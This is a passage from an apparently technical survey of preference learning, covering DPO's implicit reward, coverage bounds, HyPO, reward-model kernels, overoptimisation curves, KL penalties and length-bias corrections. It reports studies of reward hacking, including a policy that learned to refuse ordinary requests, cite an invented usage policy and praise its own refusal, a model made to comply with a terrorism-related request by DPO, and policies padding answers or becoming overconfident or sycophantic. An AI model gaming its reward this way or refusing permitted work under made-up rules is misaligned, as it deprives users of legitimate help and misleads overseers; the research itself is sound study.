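Solved for the reward, the formula gives $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt alone and so cancels from every comparison. The Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

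The policy's implicit reward is $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference policy. DPO fits this reward to the comparisons as one would fit an explicit reward model, but the function it fits is the language model itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

DPO's loss contains no norm penalty, and $\beta$ does not act as one. In the warmth example, suppose that DPO can change only the policy's mean warmth $m$, starting from a reference policy with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference in implicit reward between the slightly warm response at 1 and the neutral one at 0 is then $\beta m$. With a single comparison, the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows, for every value of $\beta$, so minimising it increases the KL divergence $m^2/2$ without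 limit. In the two-stage method, the norm penalty limited the slope to 1.63 and so the policy's mean to $1.63/\beta$. DPO has a finite optimum here only if labellers disagree. For example, if 73% of them prefer the warmer response, the fitted difference in implicit reward is 1 and the policy's mean is $1/\beta$.

### A third response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a plain answer, an apology and an insult. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. Many labellers compare the plain answer with the apology, and 73% prefer the plain answer. The DPO loss doesn't depend on the insult's probability. With $\beta=0.5$, it is lowest when the log-ratios of the other two responses differ by 2, so the plain answer must be $e^2\approx7.4$ times as probable as the apology.

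| Policy | Plain answer | Apology | Insult | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| DPO minimiser, no insults | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.43 |
| DPO minimiser, insults unchanged | 79% | 11% | 10% | 0.30 |
| DPO minimiser, mostly insults | 9% | 1% | 90% | 1.79 |

The last three policies have exactly the same loss, but the two-stage method picks one policy. With a kernel that gives different responses zero similarity, and a negligible norm penalty, the fitted scores are 0.5, −0.5 and, for the insult, 0. The KL-penalised policy then produces insults 6.7% of the time. The insult's score may well be wrong, but at least the method determines it.

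*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) has a starker version of this example, in which the loser has probability 0 and the winner and an unlabelled third response can split the remaining probability almost arbitrarily. *C2-DPO* (2025) attributes the problem to the fact that each comparison involves two unknown probabilities, but a minimum of the loss gives only one equation.

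We can see which part of the loss could have constrained the insult by writing $a$ for the lead in implicit reward and splitting the loss on one comparison:

$$-\log\sigma(a) = -\frac a2 + \log\big(e^{a/2}+e^{-a/2}\big).$$

The first term of DPO's loss favours the winner. The second, its regulariser, penalises any large gap between the two implicit rewards, and swapping the winner and the loser doesn't change it. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) observes this and points out that a term that needs no labels can also be applied to unlabelled responses. DPO applies it only to labelled ones, so the insult incurs no penalty.

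Real training runs move probability away from the labelled responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses during DPO training and found a gradual decline. It attributes the decline partly to the form of the loss, not only to the use of fixed data. The decline alone does not show that the policy got worse. These are probabilities of exact strings, so the missing probability could have gone to good paraphrases of the chosen response.

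### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues turn the example into a general result by distinguishing two kinds of coverage. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy, prompt and response. Since some policies always give the same response, this amounts to requiring that the reference policy give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Local coverage requires a bound of this form, with its own constant $C_\varepsilon$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$.

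Without global coverage, DPO can provably fail completely, even if its implicit reward is very accurate on the reference policy's responses. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ then never produces $y_3$ either. Suppose also that DPO learns a policy whose implicit reward, measured with the same $Z$ as $\pi^*$, is too low by 0.01 at both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Its mean squared error under the reference policy is only 0.0001. With $\beta=0.1$, however, its probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$ times the optimal ones, so they add up to 90.5% and the remaining 9.5% goes to $y_3$. Because the reference policy never produces $y_3$, the learned policy's KL divergence from it is infinite, and so is the shortfall in the penalised objective.

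The divergence is infinite only because the reference probability is exactly zero, and standard language models do not assign probabilities of exactly zero. With a reference probability of $e^{-100}$ instead, $y_3$ would still contribute about 9 nats to the divergence, and the error in its implicit reward would add practically nothing to the average error under the reference policy.

The two-stage method avoids this failure if the fitted scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. Applying Jensen's inequality to $\log Z$ gives

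$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[\hat r]}{\beta} \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Song and colleagues admit that a reward model with an infinite score for $y_3$ would break this method too. They assume bounded scores because developers usually clip or normalise them. A norm penalty with a bounded kernel also keeps scores bounded. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound, and in the example it is infinite at $y_3$.

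If the reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is $\varepsilon_r$, the shortfall for DPO is at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$. The bound for the two-stage method replaces $C_{\text{glo}}$ with $C_\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = 2R'/\beta$. The local constant $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$, but it may not be much smaller. Song and colleagues note that a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ allows a probability ratio of about $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y)}$, so a policy can make very rare responses common while its KL divergence stays small.

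Both constants are extremely large for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a reference probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{470}$. Under a KL limit of 1 nat, a policy can still give that response a probability of about 0.0009, so the local constant is at least about $10^{467}$. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats local coverage as a separate assumption that a KL constraint does not imply.

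The previous section's bound on the optimal policy's probability ratio is a stronger reason to prefer the two-stage method. If scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, no response becomes more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as probable, although this limit is useful only if $\beta$ is fairly large.

### Measuring the divergence on fresh samples

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from responses sampled from the current policy. If the policy starts producing insults, some of the sampled responses will be insults, and the penalty will lower their probability because their log-ratios are large. The sampled responses need no labels or reward model.

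In the three-response example, a very small KL term would select the policy that produces insults 13% of the time from among those that minimise the DPO loss. That is far better than 90%, but slightly worse than the reference policy's 10%, because the KL term contains no information about whether people like insults.

Song and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries:

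| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also drifted less than DPO when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes over the data. Its divergence was still large, at 27 nats, and its win rate remained below PPO's. Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better.

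The general chat experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 26.0%, which DPO raised to 28.4% and HyPO to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The HyPO runs on chat also included a length penalty, so the KL term may not explain all of HyPO's advantage. Sampling also slowed training, and one pass over the data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

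### When extrapolation helps

So far the unlabelled response has had nothing in common with the labelled ones. Suppose instead that the policy is log-linear, meaning that

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$$

for a fixed list of features $\phi$. The implicit reward is then $\beta\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ minus a constant for each prompt, and every gradient step moves $\theta$ by a combination of the feature differences $z_i$. If training starts at the reference policy, where $\theta=0$, then $\theta$ stays in their span, as it does for a linear reward head fitted with a norm penalty. An unlabelled response gains or loses implicit reward according to the inner products of its features with the $z_i$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) notes that in this setting a reward model and a DPO policy have the same optimal solution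 and need the same amount of data.

Song and colleagues use a small example to show how this can help. Three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, but labellers compare only the first two responses. (Song and colleagues print the reward weights as (10, 1), which would make the first response the best. The example needs (1, 10).) The features change by the same amount from the second response to the third as from the first to the second, so the fit correctly predicts that the third response beats the second by another 4.5 points. With $\beta=4.5$, the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The second response won the only comparison, but it becomes less probable than it was under the reference policy, as it should given the true rewards.

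They found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. The 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 responses, and the best response was not among them. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more probable and the preferred responses in the data less probable.

The prediction is accurate only if the features reflect what people prefer. People could dislike the third response and still compare the first two in the same way, and the policy would still give the third 67%. The extrapolation can also be extreme when the compared responses are very similar. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". Suppose a single feature measures agreement, with values of −1 for "No", −1.2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". To give "No" a lead of 1 over "Never", the weight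 has to be 5, and "Yes" then leads "No" by 10. This kind of shift can make a model unsafe. Chen and colleagues also cite a Gemma model that refused a request to help terrorists infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO training on safety-related preferences.

Without shared features, nothing guides the extrapolation. Song and colleagues simulated 500 responses with independent parameters and random rewards, and used only the first 250 in comparisons. DPO raised the average probability of the other 250, including bad ones. This result must depend on details of the training. If each response has one free logit (the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant) and the policy starts out uniform, plain gradient descent raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount. The sum of the exponentials of the labelled logits then cannot fall below its starting value,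 so the unlabelled responses cannot gain probability overall. They can gain if the loser starts out much more probable than the winner. For example, if the winner, the loser and an unlabelled response start at 10%, 80% and 10%, raising the winner's logit by 1 and lowering the loser's by 1 increases the unlabelled response's probability to 15%. Every unlabelled response gains by the same factor, regardless of its quality.

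Shared features also change how much coverage is necessary. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure coverage with a constant $C$, the largest factor, over all directions, by which the features' variance under the target policy exceeds their variance under the sampling policy. $C$ never exceeds the largest probability ratio and may be much smaller. To get within $\epsilon$ of the right parameters, a learner with labels only for the initial policy's responses needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. If DPO instead collects labels for fresh responses after each update, it needs on the order of the larger of $C\log(R/\epsilon)$ and $R^2/\epsilon^2$, where $R$ limits the size of the parameters. For $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, that is about 39,000 comparisons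 instead of a million. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch of labels is more informative. HyPO cannot get this benefit from its samples because they are unlabelled.

All of this assumes that some policy in the class matches the true reward. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), if none does, DPO finds the closest implicit reward that the class can express, weighting each pair by how often labellers compared it. The outcome therefore depends on which pairs they compared, and the resulting policy can reverse people's preferences or earn less true reward than the reference policy.

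### Two kernels fitted to the same data

A DPO-trained policy can also serve as a reward model, and several studies had found that such implicit reward models rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They trained both kinds from the same language models on the same comparisons with the same loss, so that the two differed only in how the score was computed.

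Their analysis freezes the hidden states. For an explicit model, this leaves only the linear head to train. One gradient step on a comparison changes a new response's score in proportion to $k(\text{new},\text{winner}) - k(\text{new},\text{loser})$, where $k$ is the inner product of the hidden states of two complete responses. For an implicit model, the trainable part is the matrix that turns hidden states into next-token scores. To first order in the learning rate, the update has the same form, but with the kernel

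$$k_{\text{im}}(y,y') = \beta^2\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\,(e_{y_s}-p_s)^\top(e_{y'_t}-p'_t)\; h_s^\top h'_t .$$

Here $h_s$ is the hidden state just before token $s$ of the response $y$, $p_s$ is the model's next-token distribution at that point, and $e_v$ is the vector with a 1 for token $v$ and zeros elsewhere. The primed symbols are the same quantities for $y'$.

So the two reward models amount to two kernels fitted to the same data. The explicit kernel treats responses as similar if their hidden states are similar, which often means they have similar meanings. The implicit kernel also depends on which tokens the responses contain. The first inner product in the sum is positive when two tokens are the same but can be negative when they differ, especially if each would have been plausible in the other's place, as synonyms are. Training the implicit reward model to prefer one response can therefore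 lower the score of a paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues prove that, when responses are single tokens, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% throughout training on pairs where neither token appears in the training data. Each training comparison changes the two tokens' implicit rewards by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at zero. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the shortest weight vector that gives every training winner a lead of at least 1, so by the representer theorem it lies in the span of the training pairs' feature differences.

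Razin and colleagues found an even larger failure in a controlled experiment. They trained explicit and implicit reward models, built from four small language models, to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always preferred the wrong paraphrase.

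The gap was smaller on ordinary preference data, and it did not always favour explicit models. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
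| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematical responses | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

They also tested the explanation that an implicit model must learn to generate good responses, which can be harder than recognising them. They prove that it need not: an implicit model can give every correct response a lead of $\delta$ while multiplying the total probability of correct responses by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that probability was negligible before training, it can remain negligible. In one experiment, models learned to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit model was 99.3% accurate on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit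 model, yet it could not generate any correct routes. The gap they were trying to explain also remained when they trained explicit models on the hidden states of all intermediate tokens, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward.

The theory assumes frozen hidden states, but the experiments trained all the weights, so the two kernels explain the results only approximately. They do not explain why implicit models did better on mathematics and code after training on chat, which Razin and colleagues leave open. A later benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), gave a DPO-trained Llama model an average score of 55.4 as an implicit reward model, while four explicit models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models were trained on different data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the kernels than the controlled experiments are.

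*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why a kernel that distinguishes more responses may not be better. Suppose that, in pooled judgements, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Features that are identical for A and C wrongly force a tie between them. Features that separate all three responses remove that error but expose the cycle, which no numerical score can fit. Dong and colleagues prove that the same tradeoff applies to DPO.

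## Where do reward models fail in experiments?

The kernel account predicts that a neural reward model's errors grow with a response's distance from the labelled comparisons in feature space, and that a policy optimised for high scores will come to produce responses the model scores too highly. It also predicts that a KL penalty will slow this down without making any score more accurate. There is good evidence that optimisation exploits scoring errors, and fairly good evidence that a KL penalty does not correct them. There is much less evidence about the role of distance in feature space, and some well-documented failures involve responses much like those the labellers judged.

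### Curves of proxy and true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* made the first careful measurements. Asking people to judge responses throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They treated this gold model's score as the true reward, and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

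As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial gold reward to zero. The researchers fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and takes about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak to return to zero. (It cannot be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.) The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

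The curve in the warmth example has the same form as the best-of-N curve. With the linear reward model, a policy with mean warmth $m$ had a divergence of $m^2/2$ and gained $m - m^2/6$ in true reward over the reference policy. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, then $m=\sqrt2\,d$ and the gain is $d(\sqrt2 - d/3)$. The $-d/3$ term comes from people's growing dislike of excessive warmth, which the single comparison did not show.

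As in the earlier best-of-N calculation, independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall, so the researchers similarly attribute most of the decline in their curves to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness. But they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not how far its responses were from the proxy's training data, so the experiment does not establish where the errors were.

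Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold reward than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. The kernel account predicts this, as would most theories of learning.

KL divergence was a poor measure of how much a policy had exploited its reward model. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

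### Varying the KL penalty

The same researchers trained policies with several KL weights. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward, but the gold reward was the same whatever the weight. The penalty's effect therefore resembled stopping training early, which fits the kernel account. The researchers warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings, and they used no KL penalty in their other experiments.

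*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar sweep on a small summarisation model. Larger penalty weights kept the policy's divergence lower. According to the paper, the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models. Instead of reward models, they used judges, which are language models that score a response from 0 to 9. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 examples, which they used to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then used these smaller judges to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

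Most policies trained with a judge that gave scores without reasoning first eventually earned that judge's maximum score of 9, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores still fell, but later and from a higher peak.

Liu and colleagues ran the KL sweep with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, using weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar over-optimisation at every weight. The sweep covered only one judge and one policy, and a large enough weight would have kept the policy at its starting point. The effective weights were also smaller than the stated ones. The training method, GRPO, divides rewards by their standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, so a weight of $\beta$ acts roughly like $\beta$ times that standard deviation on the judge's own scale. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a weight of 0.1 acts like 0.05, and at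 the optimum a one-point lead in the judge's score multiplies a response's odds by $e^{20}$.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses did not predict whether policies trained against it would keep gaining gold reward. The 14-billion-parameter judge scored 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge. A 4-billion-parameter judge that generated reasoning before scoring got 85.9, yet policies trained against it kept gaining gold reward.

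The Llama policy raised its gold reward by exploiting an error in the gold judge. Liu and colleagues read its responses and found that it had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. The gold judge gave one such response a score of 9 when the user had asked for an essay on self-improvement. A rising gold reward therefore does not rule out over-optimisation. The smaller judge was trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and may have acquired the same error. Reasoning judges trained without examples of that reasoning led to the usual fall in gold reward.

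### When a KL penalty helps

Other experiments found KL penalties more useful. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared a KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs, which needs no reference policy. At the same learning rate, runs with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable, while those with the bonus quickly over-optimised. The result was sensitive to the KL weight.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained four language models against standard reward models, with and without a KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of a policy trained on their own reward model, InfoRM. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the standard policy lost, so lower is better:

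| Language model | Helpfulness, no penalty | Helpfulness, KL penalty | Harmlessness, no penalty | Harmlessness, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5 | 64.4 | 63.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5 | 63.1 | 69.2 | 25.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1 | 62.1 | 69.7 | 29.7 |

The penalty greatly reduced losses on harmlessness for all four models. On helpfulness, it made both Llama models worse and the other two somewhat better.

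These results are compatible with the KL sweeps because Miao and colleagues compared finished policies, not policies at equal divergence. Stopping a run earlier improves the final policy if the run would otherwise go far past its peak, but the policy loses true reward if the penalty stops it before the peak. The same penalty weight could therefore improve harmlessness and reduce helpfulness.

A KL penalty can also preserve the reference policy's faults. One experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used an automatic check of answers instead of a learned reward. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Some wrong answers could pass the check. Training without the penalty made them rarer among the accepted answers, but the penalty pulled the policy back towards the base model, where they were more common.

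The path that training takes can affect the true reward even when the reward model and the theoretical optimum stay the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes runs that periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy. If every round reaches its optimum, $i$ rounds with penalty weight $\beta$ end at a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{i\hat r/\beta}$, which is also the optimum for the original reference with weight $\beta/i$. In practice, replacing the reference worked better than lowering the weight. The paper suggests that replacing it kept the policy near responses that the reward model scored well.

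### Over-optimised responses in feature space

Testing the prediction about distance requires looking at the features of over-optimised responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, which reported the persistent apologies described earlier, compares the hidden states of over-optimised and normal responses. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers sorted a policy's responses by hand into eight over-optimised and eight normal ones. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of each prompt and response, then computed cosine similarities, which equal 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.67 among over-optimised responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups.

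Over-optimised responses therefore looked different from normal ones, but this does not show that they were far from the reward model's training data. The hidden states came from the policy, not the reward model, and the researchers did not compare them with the labelled responses. Suppose that apologies have features (0, 1) and direct answers have features (1, 0). Their similarity is zero, but if people have scored examples of both, the power function of a linear kernel is zero at both. Sorting the responses by hand may also have favoured those with an obvious shared pattern, which would be similar to one another anyway.

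Miao and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their InfoRM reward model compresses each response into a short vector $s$, and its training penalises information in $s$ that does not help to predict preferences. They measured how far each response lay from those of the supervised model, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $s$ over the supervised model's responses. Like the factor in the earlier error bound for a linear reward head, this distance is large for a departure in a direction along which the known responses barely vary. GPT-4 identified over-optimised responses from a list of common patterns. They had much larger distances than normal responses, and the result held for four language models on 15 datasets.

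However, Miao and colleagues did not find this pattern in standard reward models. So the distance seems to be informative only in a suitable feature space, which a standard reward model may not learn. One possible reason is that over-optimised responses often differ from normal ones in features such as length, which vary so much in ordinary text that even a large change gives a small Mahalanobis distance. Also, $D$ measures distance from the supervised model's responses. Miao and colleagues trained that model on one dataset and the reward models on others, so a response could be far from the supervised model's output but close to the labelled comparisons.

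### Biases learned from the labels

A reward model can also learn a bias that is present in its labels. Suppose the true reward is quality $q$, but labellers also favour length $l$ and choose as if the reward were $q + 0.5l$. If the comparisons vary quality and length independently, a linear reward model trained on enough of them learns $q + 0.5l$ and predicts the labellers' choices as well as any model could. It then gives a padded response with quality 2 and length 10 a score of 7, and a concise one with quality 5 and length 2 a score of 6.

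No measure of distance from the data would detect this error. The comparisons cover both features well, so the power function for noisy labels is close to zero for the gap between these two responses, and more comparisons from the same labellers would only make it smaller. The reward model in the earlier example also favours long responses, but it does so because quality and length always rose together in its data. No comparison separated the two features, so the power function could have given a warning.

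In the earlier formula for the error, this bias is part of the bracketed term, which is the error within the span of the data. More labels shrink that term only if the labels reflect the true reward. The norm penalty does not help much, because it shrinks the weights on both quality and length.

A reward model can also learn a length bias from accurate labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be longer and better. If the reward model has no feature for informativeness, it may fit the labels best by putting weight on length, and a policy can then raise its score by padding its answers.

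Experiments with a gold model cannot detect the labellers' biases. The gold model supplies both the labels and the true reward, so any bias it has towards longer responses counts as correct. The same paper's curves therefore leave out one source of over-optimisation, a limitation it acknowledges.

A KL penalty is also weaker against biases of this kind. They often favour responses that are already common, such as apologies, and making these more frequent adds much less divergence than making a very rare response common.

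### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers who notice a length bias usually try to remove it, for example by subtracting a penalty for each token. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can push a policy towards another feature that also raises the reward model's score.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an open reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The KL weight was 0.02, and they ran each setting with four random seeds. Comparing the runs without a length penalty to those with the largest one:

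| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty worked as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the policy became more confident and answered fewer open-ended questions correctly. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may also leave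 less room to work out a fact.

A small calculation shows how removing a bias can have this effect. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1 to length and 1 to confidence. Under the reference policy, both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. With a linear reward, the optimal KL-penalised policy shifts the mean features by the reference policy's covariance matrix times the weights, divided by $\beta$. Take $\beta=1$ and set the weight on length to zero:

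| Correlation of length and confidence under the reference policy | Mean length, before → after | Mean confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (longer responses hedge more) | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| +0.5 (longer responses hedge less) | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

The correction shortens responses in both cases, but it doubles the shift towards confidence in the first and reduces that shift by a third in the second. Both cases use the same reward model and the same correction, so nobody could tell the cases apart by examining the reward model's weights.

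Lamparth and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two distributions. The audit distribution is the fixed set of responses on which developers measure a bias and test their correction. The policy's distribution is the set of responses a policy produces after optimisation against the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can give identical results on the audit distribution. Their proof changes only the reference policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit data fixed. Even an audit with access to the true reward of every audited response would not distinguish these three outcomes.

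They also found this gap with published corrections. One method estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 with all prompts pooled. But best-of-N chooses among responses to a single prompt, and within prompts, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter responses. Three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended up favouring longer responses, and the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

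Other features may be linked to length in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy in their own training runs.

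To detect a shift between biases, developers can optimise a policy against the reward before and after the correction, then compare the two policies' true reward and other features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to identify the outcome, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The comparison requires a good measure of true reward and a list of the features that might change. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to confirm that a correction had succeeded. Twelve measured an improvement in the optimised policy but did not track the other biases that might have grown. Even a developer who tracked length, confidence and sycophancy could miss a shift to an unmeasured feature.

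## Which corrections reach the region the penalties miss?

A norm penalty gives zero weight to directions that the comparisons never covered, and a KL penalty does not depend on where those directions lie. Developers can still handle responses in those directions by lowering their scores, penalising the policy more for moving towards them, or collecting labels for them. The dangerous response from the earlier examples is a convenient test case. The true reward is $h-5g$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $g$ is dangerous information, but a reward model fitted to filtered data scores the dangerous response above a safe one.

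### Subtracting the power function

The power function bounds the reward model's error, so the theory suggests subtracting a multiple of it from the score:

$$\hat r_{\text{low}}(x) = \hat r(x) - \kappa P_\eta(x).$$

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this pessimism. If $\kappa$ equals $\beta_n$ from the earlier error band, then $\hat r_{\text{low}}$ never exceeds the true reward as long as the band holds. Let $\tilde x$ be the response with the highest $\hat r_{\text{low}}$, and let $x^\circ$ be any other response. Then

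$$r^*(\tilde x) \ge \hat r_{\text{low}}(\tilde x) \ge \hat r_{\text{low}}(x^\circ) \ge r^*(x^\circ) - 2\beta_n P_\eta(x^\circ).$$

The earlier bound for a policy that maximises $\hat r$ also contained $P_\eta$ at the chosen response, and nothing kept that term small. The bound here does not contain that term, so the chosen response is almost as good as any response that the data cover well, however wrong the reward model is elsewhere.

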